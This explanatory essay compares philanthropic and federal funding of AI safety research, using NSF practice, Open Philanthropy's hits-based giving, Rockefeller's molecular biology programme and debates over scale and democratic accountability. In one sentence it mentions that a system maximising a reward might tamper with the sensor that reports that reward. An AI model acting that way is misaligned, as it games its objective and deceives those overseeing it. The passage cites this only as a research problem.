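# Philanthropic funding as a substitute for public research funding in AI safety

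## Two ways to pay for a new research field

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as work on making a system pursue the goals its designers intended, and some concerns what governments and companies should do about the risks. Very few people worked on it full-time before 2015. The field then grew quickly, and outside the AI companies a handful of wealthy donors paid for most of the growth. By contrast, American academic science since the Second World War has grown mostly on grants from government science agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which award research money by open competition. How the two kinds of funder work partly determines whether the donors took the agencies' place in AI safety, and what the field gained or lost by it.

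### What a science agency does

Congress funds NSF through a budget it sets each year. NSF distributes the money through peer review, in which outside researchers in the same or nearby fields select proposals. The agency calls this merit review, and its *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023) reports that NSF distributes more than $8.5 billion a year this way.

A grant usually starts with a public call for proposals. NSF allows at least 90 days for replies, and the applicant's institution, normally a university, must submit the proposal. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff, then usually picks at least three outside experts to judge the proposal on intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning its likely effect on society. The officer doesn't have to follow their advice and also considers the balance of the whole portfolio. The officer may also weigh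 "capacity building in a new and promising research area", which allows support for a young field. The officer sends a recommendation to a division director, and if the director agrees, a separate office commits the money to the institution. NSF tries to answer within six months. Rejected applicants also receive the reviews and may revise and resubmit.

NSF made 11,344 new awards in fiscal 2021, with a success rate of 26 percent, according to Seger (2023), in *Recent Report Highlights Trends for NSF Awards*. Researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for each award.

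The winning group gets several years of funding for salaries, equipment and travel. The university also gets overheads, a percentage added to the direct costs that goes towards buildings and administration. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American medical research agency, the overhead rate was 8 percent at first and 25 percent by 1958 (Stephan 2015, *The Endless Frontier*).

Agencies also pay for doctoral students. A fellowship goes to a student the agency has chosen. A training grant goes to a university, which chooses the students. An assistantship comes out of a professor's research grant, and the student works on the professor's project. By Stephan's figures, NSF supported almost 11,000 graduate students in 1966, 23 percent of them on fellowships, 36 percent on traineeships and 35 percent as research assistants. For fiscal 2021, Seger gives about 30,300 graduate students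 and 5,000 postdoctoral researchers. Research grants therefore enlarge a field even when they are meant to produce a particular result, because some of the students later write proposals of their own. NSF's biological and medical division received about 300 proposals in 1952 and 2,462 in 1968.

A young field can get funding through this system in two ways. Its researchers can apply to existing programmes, where they compete with researchers from established fields and the reviewers may not know the new one. Or the agency can create a programme for the field, with its own budget and reviewers.

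### What a private donor can do instead

Private donors can commit money as soon as someone persuades them, because nobody votes on their budget. They don't have to hold an open competition, consult outside experts or explain a refusal. They can support a nonprofit that has no university behind it, or pay one person for a year's work. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes how AI safety at first had no degree programmes or recognised credentials for donors to go by. Donors still backed individuals and teams, paid for online courses, and supported training organisations whose founders had not followed the usual academic path.

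Much of what donors pay for is nonetheless familiar. Muehlhauser (2017), in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, studied eight earlier fields and movements, from bioethics to American environmentalism, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He concluded that the "obvious" methods (workshops, conferences, fellowships, professorships, research centres, calls for proposals) "often work". Public agencies use most of these methods too. Spending that aims to enlarge a field, and not only to buy particular results, is called field-building. Donors can also hold open competitions, which is how one large gift to AI safety research was distributed in 2015.

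The finances of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, show how public and philanthropic funding differed for a recipient. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* records what FHI's manager told Beckstead, who also worked there and warned readers of a possible bias. Oxford charged full overheads on posts funded by British research councils but usually waived them for posts funded by donors, so a donor's pound bought more research time. Bostrom and Daniel Dewey, who held a fellowship from a single donor, could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. Their colleagues could largely do so, but under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders".

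A donor's grants can also end if he changes his mind or loses his fortune. Congress can cut an agency's budget, and an agency can close a programme, but those decisions leave a public record and usually take time. Institutional funding can have gaps too. FHI had recently run down its reserves to keep two researchers between institutional grants, and Ó hÉigeartaigh said such gaps had to be covered "quite frequently".

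### From foundations to the federal government

American science relied on private money before it relied on federal money. Universities and medical schools spent about $31 million on research in 1940, and Stephan reports that almost all of it came from endowments, private foundations and donations. Federal support was small and came mostly through contracts rather than grants. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* reports that medical research at universities and hospitals depended mainly on a few foundations for the first half of the twentieth century, above all the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation.

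By the end of the Second World War, radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb had convinced many officials that science needed public support. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, proposed in his 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier* that the federal government pay for basic research at universities, as well as scholarships and fellowships. Carnegie Science, where Bush was president at the time, sums up his model as "public funding, independent execution, merit-based review". Politicians argued for five years over the agency he proposed, partly over whether to spread its money geographically. Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950. In 1952 it made its first 98 grants, worth $1.1 million in all, to 60 colleges and universities.

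NSF's budget grew from $3.5 million in 1952 to $158.6 million in 1960, and NIH's grew from $25 million in 1948 to about $400 million in 1960. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, federal support for university research, adjusted for inflation, nearly quadrupled in ten years.

The agencies actively sought proposals in those years. NIH staff toured the country asking scientists to apply, and one official recalled that travelling 200,000 miles a year was not unusual. NIH regarded the shortage of qualified researchers as its main bottleneck, so it funded people as well as projects. Stephan credits federal money with much of the growth that followed. The number of science and engineering doctorates tripled during the 1960s, and many of the new graduates came from doctoral programmes that had not existed before the war.

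Foundations cut back their funding of science as the federal government began to fund it. Robert Conn, president of the Kavli Foundation, writes in the National Academies' *Science and Philanthropy* (2020) that they did so because they believed the government was better suited to the role. New fortunes have brought private donors back in recent decades, though government agencies were already funding research by then. AI safety research is unusual because private donors funded it before the government did, even though public research funding was long established.

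### The field at the end of 2014

At that point the field consisted of two small organisations and several that had barely started. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that spending in 2014 was $1.75 million, almost all of it at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The estimate covers organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence (the risk that AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity or its prospects). It counts only what each organisation spent on that work and leaves out mainstream computer science on checking and controlling software, so a wider definition would give a larger total.

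MIRI relied on donations, which came to $1,237,557 in 2014, according to its *2014 review* (2015). About a fifth of that came from the foundation of the investor Peter Thiel, and other large donors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. It spent much of 2014 on recruitment, writing a research agenda and a study guide and helping groups of mathematicians and computer scientists in fourteen places hold workshops on its research problems. A public agency would recognise this as field-building, but MIRI paid for it with donations, and no university offered a degree in the subject.

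FHI was a partial exception in a field created by private gifts. Its budget was about £700,000 a year, and more than 80 percent of it came from industry and academic funders, according to Beckstead's notes. Much of that money was for broader subjects, such as systemic risk and the effects of future technology. A British research council was also considering a small application from FHI. Public money could therefore reach researchers interested in AI safety, though not through a programme on AI safety.

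No such programme seems to have existed, though the evidence is indirect. The charity evaluator GiveWell spoke with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* records his view that money from NSF or from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was "conceivable but unlikely" until the field had a technical framework, which he thought would take a few years. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, Dietterich, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, spoke of getting NSF interested in AI safety as something for the long run. He found funding agencies less interested in safety than in making AI systems more capable, and thought that safety proposals might be hard to evaluate. In July 2015 MIRI's *An Astounding Year* still described talks with NSF about extending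 its funding to these concerns. Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey of the subject listed only one funder, the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

Public money did fund work on related problems. Russell mentioned a US Air Force programme on testing and verifying autonomous systems, and Dietterich mentioned military funding for machines that consult a human operator on hard decisions. People disagree about whether this was already AI safety research under another name.

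### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who call private money a substitute for public research funding may be making any of three claims, so they often misunderstand one another when they argue.

The more modest way is gap-filling, in which donors pay for research that no public body is funding. In early 2014, for example, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was getting started on £60,000 from Jaan Tallinn and a few smaller sums, after the European Research Council had narrowly turned down its large proposal.

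In functional replacement, donors do the work a public agency would otherwise do, such as selecting projects, supporting students and founding centres. Before the war, for example, the Rockefeller Foundation paid young scientists to continue their research after the doctorate, as NIH later did on a far larger scale. Gap-filling does not require donors to do this work, so someone can fill a gap by sending MIRI a cheque without reviewing any proposals.

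Displacement, or crowding out, means that private money causes public funding to be lower than it would have been. If NSF officials considered a programme on AI safety but dropped it because donors already supported the best groups, those donors would have displaced public funding, however useful their grants were. The reverse happened after 1945, when public money caused the foundations to retreat.

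The opposite effect is crowding in, where money from one source attracts money from another. CSER hoped for this in 2014. A foundation that typically paid half the cost of a project had shown interest, and CSER planned to put its small donations towards the other half.

These claims need different evidence. Past budgets can show whether donors filled a gap, and a list of what donors did can show how much of an agency's work they took over. Displacement is harder to establish because it depends on what agencies would have spent if donors had not funded the field. The answer may also change over time. A grant that filled a gap in 2015 could discourage or attract public spending ten years later.

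### Who paid, 2015–2026

In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that passed the money on to researchers. Later that year he, Thiel, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in announced backing, to build advanced AI as well as to make it safe. By the end of 2016 Google DeepMind and OpenAI were paying safety researchers. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and soon became the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023 on Campos and Schiff's count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, started in 2019. The FTX Future Fund gave grants for some months in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. In 2023 NSF opened a programme on the safety of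 learning systems, with Open Philanthropy sharing the cost, and the British government founded an AI safety institute. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

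## The case that donors paid for what science agencies would not

Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, began funding AI safety because it expected few others to do so. Its staff thought private donors were better placed than governments to support new and unproven research, and they studied earlier fields that foundations had helped to build. On this view, donors paid for work that science agencies were not funding and would not have funded for years.

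### Choosing what others neglect

Open Philanthropy compared causes by their importance, neglectedness (how little others were doing about them) and tractability (whether more money and effort would achieve anything). In April 2016 it published an essay on "hits-based giving" by Holden Karnofsky, who approved its grants with Cari Tuna. Karnofsky suspected that good philanthropy resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

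Karnofsky gave a simplified example in which one $1 million grant will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and another has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. A grant's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Both grants have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so a donor who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one. If the risky grant could prevent 6,000 deaths, that donor should choose it, even though it would still have a 90 percent chance of failing. Such a donor must also accept long runs of failure. The chance that ten independent risky grants all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

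Several of the rules Karnofsky drew from this would be hard for a public agency to adopt. Open Philanthropy would not insist on strong evidence, which usually exists only where others have already spent heavily. It would study expert opinion without deferring to it. Few people would make each decision, because a compromise among many is likely to be defensible but not outstanding. Staff could take advice from friends and recommend grants to them, provided they disclosed the connection to the decision-makers. Karnofsky accepted that outsiders would often think his staff overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk the outsiders would be right.

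He also argued that philanthropists should do what other funders cannot. They have less money than governments and investors, but they do not have to make a profit or justify their choices to a wide audience. He therefore advised against funding work that seemed a natural fit for another funder, because the donor may only be acting a little sooner than that funder would, or may be funding something it had good reason to refuse. One of his examples was the contraceptive pill. By one historian's account, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on it, and Karnofsky believed that controversy had kept the government and other funders away.

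Later in 2016, Karnofsky applied the three criteria to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He based its importance on the prospect of "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was moderately confident that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10 percent, and thought that misuse or an accident could then cause a global catastrophe.

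Karnofsky based his judgment that the field was neglected on a survey of researchers, funders and institutions. A few organisations worked on the risks, but they had little contact with mainstream AI research, whose culture and institutions gave people little incentive to join in. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. Much of the case for donors depends on his brief remark that some government funders were interested but appeared "to operate under heavy constraints".

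His biggest reservation had been tractability. He changed his mind partly because AI researchers could already work on some of the technical problems. One such problem is that a system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward. He also thought that bringing more technically trained people into the field could be valuable even if their first projects produced nothing useful.

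Karnofsky listed several doubts, including that AI companies and academic researchers might end up covering everything Open Philanthropy planned to fund. He also worried about an "echo chamber", because his advisers and many of the existing organisations belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. To test his views, he asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers his staff did not know well, and had 25. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, though a few prominent researchers he thought might be sceptics declined to talk.

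### Peer review without peers

Peer review needs people who can judge a proposal. In an established field, they roughly agree on which questions matter, what counts as a result and who has done good work. A new field has few such people, and most of them may be applying for the same money. The agency then has to ask researchers from neighbouring fields, who will compare the proposal with work whose methods they know and trust. Even if none of them is hostile, a proposal that divides reviewers will often lose to one they all consider solid when the agency funds about one in four. Researchers in the new field then have no results to put in their next application.

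FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research and development, similarly argued in May 2026 that neither NIH nor venture capitalists specialise in creating new fields. NIH review panels can lean towards consensus work in existing fields, and venture capitalists towards whatever can make a profit within ten years.

This is a reason to expect a bias, but its size depends on the agency. An NSF programme officer can go against the reviewers to favour a new area. Open Philanthropy also wanted experts to review technical work. It helped fund the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition, in which an expert panel chose the projects, and Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing them. The argument is therefore stronger on who should choose a new field than on who should choose the projects within it.

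### Warren Weaver and molecular biology

The best precedent for this view began in 1932, when the Rockefeller Foundation hired Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, to run its natural sciences division. *Warren Weaver*, Rees's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, puts the division's funds at roughly $2 million a year, a large share of all the money then available for research in the United States. The foundation had been spending much of the division's money on physics and chemistry. Weaver urged the trustees to fund work that applied the methods and instruments of those sciences to the basic problems of biology. He also told them that he was the wrong man to run such a programme because he had no training in biology.

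Dean Rusk, a later president of the foundation, gave four reasons why the trustees agreed. The life sciences would help people understand themselves, they were close to medicine and public health, they seemed ready for rapid progress, and they were not getting the money and attention their promise deserved. These reasons cover all three of Karnofsky's criteria, but Rusk was writing in 1958, when the choice had clearly turned out well.

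Weaver chose the field first, then looked for people. According to FreakTakes, the division had previously funded the best ideas across broad areas of science until the money ran out. Weaver thought this spread the money too thinly to have much effect. He and his staff used the foundation's contacts in Europe and America to find researchers whose work crossed disciplines, and persuaded them to take up biological problems. The Rockefeller Archive Center lists major grants to the California Institute of Technology and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala. The money supported Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes govern metabolism. In 1938 Weaver named the new field "molecular biology".

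By the newsletter's estimate, about 80 percent of the division's budget went to the field for roughly two decades before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Weaver put his total grants in experimental biology between 1932 and 1959 at about $90 million. For the first five years, many of the key experiments failed or barely worked. *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation* records that scientists who moved into the field from physics and biochemistry in the mid-1940s still saw it as a gamble.

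As evidence of success, Weaver liked to cite a count Beadle made in the late 1960s. Beadle found 18 scientists who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology and won Nobel prizes between 1954 and 1965. The foundation had supported 15 of them, on average more than 19 years before the prize. Weaver thought the timing mattered most because it meant his division had found these scientists long before they were famous.

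Government and industry were funding the field on a larger scale by the 1950s, and Weaver himself urged the Rockefeller Foundation to withdraw. The foundation says it closed the initiative in 1951, after 18 years. Weaver then turned to agriculture and supported crop research that helped start the Green Revolution, the large rise in harvests in poorer countries.

### How much credit the foundation deserves

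Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". Some historians think this is far too strong. Pnina Abir-Am's 1982 reappraisal of the foundation's policy started a long argument, and four other scholars replied to her. According to García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, Abir-Am's position is that the foundation sped up the spread of molecular methods through the life sciences but did not directly bring about molecular biology as it emerged in the 1960s. García Deister extends the criticism to the operon model, an explanation of how bacteria switch genes on and off. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the start of the field. Someone who dates it to the new instruments and methods of the 1930s will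 give Weaver more credit than someone who dates it to the theories of the 1960s.

In a 1978 article that Rees quotes, Robert Kohler, who later wrote *Partners in Science*, a history of foundations and natural scientists, credited Weaver with choosing the areas to develop, leaving the research itself to the scientists, and learning to run a large programme of fairly small grants. Kohler thought that federal science agencies took much of their way of working from the foundation after the war. A donor can influence how agencies work without being the reason a particular discovery happened.

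The Nobel count is also weaker evidence than it looks. Beadle was himself a grantee and one of the laureates. More importantly, the foundation paid for so much pre-war research that many able biologists would have had a Rockefeller grant whether or not Weaver was good at choosing them. A fair test would compare the laureates with equally promising scientists he turned down. The physicist Max Delbrück said in 1967 that he could hardly have made his contributions to biology without the foundation's support from 1937 to the mid-1940s, but he was speaking only for himself, and as a grateful recipient.

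Weaver's story has also survived because it ended well. Foundations must have backed other new fields that came to nothing, and few people write histories of those. Open Philanthropy's essay says in a footnote that its examples may suffer from this survivorship bias. Karnofsky replied that he had not picked them from a huge number of cases, since each donor would probably have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists for that issue. That helps a little, but he could not say how many failures there were for each success, which a donor needs to know to judge whether the method works. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to get it done.

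### Bioethics and other young fields

A year after Karnofsky's essays, Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* gave Open Philanthropy a wider set of precedents. He drew candidates from the organisation's earlier research on the history of philanthropy, an almanac of American giving, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He favoured those that resembled AI risk research in mid-2016 and had useful written histories. He read or skimmed more than 50 books but looked closely only at bioethics, and warned that his impressions of the other fields were more likely to be wrong.

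In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly preferred to avoid. Theologians and philosophers began to study them full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the early funding for the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, which held workshops, hosted visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. People it hired early on wrote two of the field's most influential documents, the Belmont Report and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

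These scholars were the obvious experts to call when commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, and they also wrote the textbooks. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Muehlhauser estimated that the early funders spent $10–20 million to achieve this. He thought the field would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists among them, though he could not be sure.

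Bioethics is nonetheless a poor example of donors paying for what the government would not. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, was an early funder and helped pay for the Hastings Center. The field also benefited from an unusual opening, since American doctors had left vacant the role that donors paid bioethicists to fill. According to one history that Muehlhauser found compelling, new medical technology caused the same dilemmas in Europe, but medical societies there had kept their authority over ethics and bioethicists had much less influence.

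Muehlhauser found that the familiar methods of building a field often work. He also concluded that fields differ enormously in who pays for them, how actively donors direct the work, and how much of the growth comes from outside events. The John A. Hartford Foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million to American geriatrics, the medicine of old age, and Muehlhauser had little doubt that the foundation made the field grow much faster. American environmentalism depended more on small donors and a sudden change in public opinion. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who wanted the government to give more attention to pollution rose from 17 to 53 percent.

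Muehlhauser did include two fields that hardly grew, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics. Cryonics is the freezing of people whom medicine can no longer keep alive, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Philanthropists did much to keep it going for decades, yet companies had preserved only about 250 people. The idea may not work. Muehlhauser also suspected that its advocates had hurt their chances by seeking publicity before doing much science, and by disparaging the biologists whose help they needed.

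### What would have to be true of AI safety

Weaver's example applies to AI safety only if public agencies' unwillingness to fund the field lasted long enough that waiting for them would have done harm. Weaver started 18 years before NSF existed, so his success shows that a foundation can build a field when there is no large public funder of basic research. AI safety's donors started when NSF was spending billions of dollars a year. Their case depends on what NSF would have done with AI safety proposals, and the doubts Russell and Dietterich voiced in 2014 were mainly about the following few years.

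The donors' staff also had to recognise good work. Weaver could recruit physicists and chemists who had already proved themselves, and other scientists could check their results within a few years. In 2016 much AI safety research concerned systems that nobody had built, so donors had less evidence for judging it. The field also needed the goodwill of mainstream AI researchers to avoid being marginalised, as cryonics was.

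AI safety funders may also have less time than Weaver did. His laureates won the prize an average of 19 years after their first Rockefeller money. Their research came sooner than the recognition, but on the same schedule a grant made in 2016 would not lead to a prize until 2035. Karnofsky had made AI a priority because transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and research on its risks has to be ready before the systems arrive.

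Finally, Weaver could hand molecular biology over to public funders. Federal science budgets grew after the war for reasons that had little to do with him, but that money could support the field once the foundation left. Donors to AI safety could withdraw in the same way only if public agencies were willing to take over. Otherwise, they would have to keep paying for the field themselves.

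## The case that private money cannot replace public money

Many people who study or run science philanthropy doubt that donors could support science as a whole without public agencies. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, argued this in "Private money cannot replace public funding of science", an editorial published in *Science* on 26 February 2026. According to AcademicJobs' *Science Journal Issues Stark Warning on US Science Funding*, she accepts that donors have stepped up since the US government proposed cutting its science budgets, but argues that they cannot replace stable public investment, which has historically driven the basic discoveries that benefit society.

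People who take this view mainly object that donors have far less money than governments and that nobody elected donors to decide what scientists should study.

### How much donors pay for

The Science Philanthropy Alliance, which advises donors on funding basic science, estimates in its *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* that in 2024 philanthropy paid for $27.0 billion, or 21 percent, of the basic and applied research at American universities and nonprofit research organisations. The federal government paid for $63.3 billion, or half.

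Kate Lowry, the Alliance's strategy director, gave a fuller breakdown for 2023 in a talk at the National Academies (Lowry (2025), in *Science Philanthropy*). The total was nearly $115 billion, and the last row below is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

| Source of research money, 2023 | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 58.6 | 51% |
| Current giving by foundations and other nonprofits | 16.8 | 15% |
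| Payout from endowments | 7.4 | 6% |
| Universities' other income | 19.2 | 17% |
| Business, state and local government | about 13 | 11% |

Endowment payout is what universities draw each year from past gifts and the investment gains on them. The figure is a rough estimate, because universities report little about where their own research money comes from. In *Science Philanthropy’s Implications for American Leadership in Innovation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Robert Conn and three colleagues explain that they count a quarter of what universities spend on research from their own funds as philanthropy and attribute the rest to other income, such as medical fees and patents.

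Estimates of philanthropy's share of basic research funding depend on how they treat universities' own money. STINT's *The Role of Science* (2024) reports that the Science Philanthropy Alliance's first study attributed nearly 40 percent of funding in 2021 to philanthropy. The Alliance (2025) later attributed almost the same share, 39 percent in 2023, to philanthropy and universities' own money combined. That combined share has grown from 14 percent in 1965, when the federal government paid for 76 percent of basic research, but the federal government still pays for about half.

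Donors could not cover the federal half even if they all wanted to. American private foundations held a little over $800 billion in 2014, according to Rob Reich in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Hujber notes that endowments generally need not pay out more than 5 percent a year. On $800 billion that is $40 billion, which is well short of federal research spending and also has to cover schools, hospitals, the arts and other causes. Foundations have grown since 2014, and they could spend their capital as well as their income, but that would leave them less to give in later years.

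This argument assumes that science should stay roughly as large as it is. The National Association of Scholars, an American group critical of universities, disagrees. The announcement of its February 2026 report, *How Government Funding Broke American Science*, proposes ending government support for academic science over 10 to 20 years. Philanthropy and university funds would pay for basic research, as they did before the Second World War. Someone who wants much less scientific research can accept all of the Alliance's figures and still think private money would be enough.

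### What donors choose to pay for

Even if donors had enough money, they might not spend it where governments do. The main evidence comes from *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (2013; working paper 2012), by Fiona Murray of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Murray studied the 50 universities that spent the most on research, using NSF's statistics on research spending, a survey of gifts to universities, a database of foundation grants taken from tax returns, and a list of large individual gifts.

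NSF sorts university research spending by source but has no category for philanthropy, so Murray estimated it by adding two categories together. "Other" funds, $2.4 billion in 2009, are largely foundation grants. "Institutional" funds, $4.3 billion, are what universities spend from their own resources, which she assumed came from gifts and endowments. The federal government supplied $15 billion, industry $1.7 billion and the states $1.5 billion. By this estimate, philanthropy's share was 27 percent, which Murray describes as "almost 30%".

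That share is probably too high. If only a quarter of institutional funds came from philanthropy, as Conn and his colleagues assume for later years, it would be about 14 percent. The true figure depends on how universities spend their own money, which neither method measures directly.

Murray's findings on what the money paid for don't depend on this assumption. She sorted individual gifts of more than $10 million by field and compared them with federal funding. About 73 percent of the gift money went to what she called translational fields, which try to use knowledge to solve practical problems, compared with 56 percent of federal money. Medicine alone received 57 percent of the gift money and 35 percent of the federal money. The physical sciences, mathematics and computer science together received 4 percent of the gift money and 14 percent of the federal money. The sorting is crude, since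 it counts all engineering as translational and leaves out smaller gifts, but seven of the ten largest foundation funders also favored translational fields.

Murray concluded that most donors add money to fields that governments already support well, and that few look for gaps. Donors also rarely coordinate, so nobody is responsible for the fields they all ignore. If donors replaced the government and kept their current preferences, medicine would do well and physics would suffer.

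### "Gaps, not gulfs"

Some foundation leaders agree that philanthropy cannot replace federal funding. Harvey Fineberg, a former president of the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, said philanthropies can "fill gaps, not gulfs" (*Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding*, Physics Today, 2026). The foundation had set aside $55 million for about 400 postdoctoral researchers when federal money became uncertain. The White House proposed a 37 percent cut in federal research funding, which Congress largely rejected. Based on the 2023 figures, that cut would have been about $22 billion, nearly 400 times the amount the foundation set aside.

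These leaders see their role as paying for early work that an agency may later support. Cynthia Friend, president of the Kavli Foundation, said that researchers need "a proof of principle" before federal funding is realistic. Conn and his colleagues cite the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, a project to map the sky that began with $8 million from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. It has since run for more than 25 years on both government and private money.

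The arrangement needs a public funder to take over from the foundation. Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas whose work depends mostly on philanthropy, told Physics Today that federal agencies renew grants for good work, whereas foundations often move on once an idea has proved itself and is no longer risky. Karnofsky saw a willingness to take risks as one of philanthropy's main strengths, but it can also mean that a researcher loses a grant because the project succeeded.

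### Who answers to the public

Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, sets out the objection from democracy in his book *Just Giving* and in an article adapted from it for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Foundations have neither customers nor voters, whereas a company that sells things nobody wants goes out of business, and voters can remove officials whose spending they dislike. Applicants and grantees know foundations' work best, but they have good reason not to criticise them. Louis Brandeis, who later joined the US Supreme Court, raised the same worry in 1916, when he told a Senate committee that the Rockefeller Foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations".

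Reich also argues that the public pays for part of philanthropy. Under the American tax rules of 2017, a donor in the top bracket, then about 39 percent, who gave $1,000 to charity paid $390 less in tax, so the gift cost the donor only $610. A donor with a lower income received a smaller subsidy for the same gift, or none. By Reich's figures, these tax breaks cost the federal government more than $50 billion in 2016. When a rich person funds a research programme, taxpayers may therefore be paying for part of it without having had a say in the choice.

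Yet Reich does not want to abolish foundations. He thinks the freedom that makes them undemocratic can also make them useful, because they can support long experiments that politicians and companies would avoid. He calls this the discovery argument and considers it a better justification for foundations than the pluralism argument, which holds that many private funders keep the government from being the only judge of what counts as a public good.

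Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, replied that democracies could pay for discovery themselves, for instance with public grants awarded by jury or by lot. Reich answered in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy* that this was not very different from what NSF already does. But he thought politicians find it harder to interfere with foundations than with such an agency, and he pointed out that the Senate had recently voted to stop NSF from supporting nearly all political science research. He also thought foundations cost the public less, because most of their money is private even after counting the tax subsidy.

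Reich admitted that he did not know whether foundations were making discoveries of this kind. His defence therefore describes what foundations could do to deserve their privileges, and each foundation still has to show that it does so.

According to CSIP Ashoka's *Just Giving*, a review of the book, Reich also thinks foundations can help secure justice between generations. That suits donors who worry about existential risk, since elected officials have less reason to protect unborn people, who cannot vote or pay taxes. But donors who claim to act for unborn people cannot ask them what they want either.

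### A field small enough to fund privately

The argument from scale applies to science as a whole, and AI safety is a tiny part of it. Open Philanthropy granted the field $330 million over several years up to 2023, about 0.5% of what the federal government spent on university and nonprofit research in 2024 alone. Donors can easily fund a field of this size, even though they could never replace the federal science budget.

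Other small fields have relied on donors in this way. In 2001 the Bush administration restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells but left private funding alone, so Harvard scientists turned to wealthy individuals. According to Murray, a $5 million challenge grant helped them raise more than $40 million in less than two years. She also credits the Gates Foundation with greatly increasing support for malaria research, which governments had funded poorly. Her criticism that donors crowd into popular fields does not apply to AI safety's first donors, who, like these exceptions, chose a neglected field.

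A small field can depend on public money that doesn't appear in its own budget. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and other donors gave more than $60 million for a telescope in California to search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. The observatory also relied on NSF grants and state money to operate, and when both fell in 2008, Allen had to give more. AI safety depends on public money through the years of training its researchers need. The federal government supports a quarter of America's doctoral students in science and engineering and nearly half of its postdoctoral researchers. An AI safety organisation that hires one of these researchers benefits from training its donors did not pay for. The scale of public funding therefore still matters, since donors can afford to fund AI safety partly because the public pays for the much larger system that trains its researchers.

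Raizen's point about renewal also holds, and may matter more in a small field. A physicist who loses a foundation grant can apply to an established federal programme. AI safety had no such programme for most of its history, so researchers who lost their main donor had to find another or leave. Donors can easily keep funding the field because its costs are low, but they are not obliged to. Public money is not always steady either, as the stem cell researchers and the telescope's operators discovered. Researchers are safest with several funders who are unlikely to withdraw at the same time.

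The objection from democracy applies whatever the size of the field. It is arguably stronger when there are few donors, because the pluralist argument for private funding works best when many funders disagree. Private money did make science as a whole more varied by supporting a subject that governments were neglecting. But an AI safety researcher turned down by the main grantmaker had few other sources of funding.

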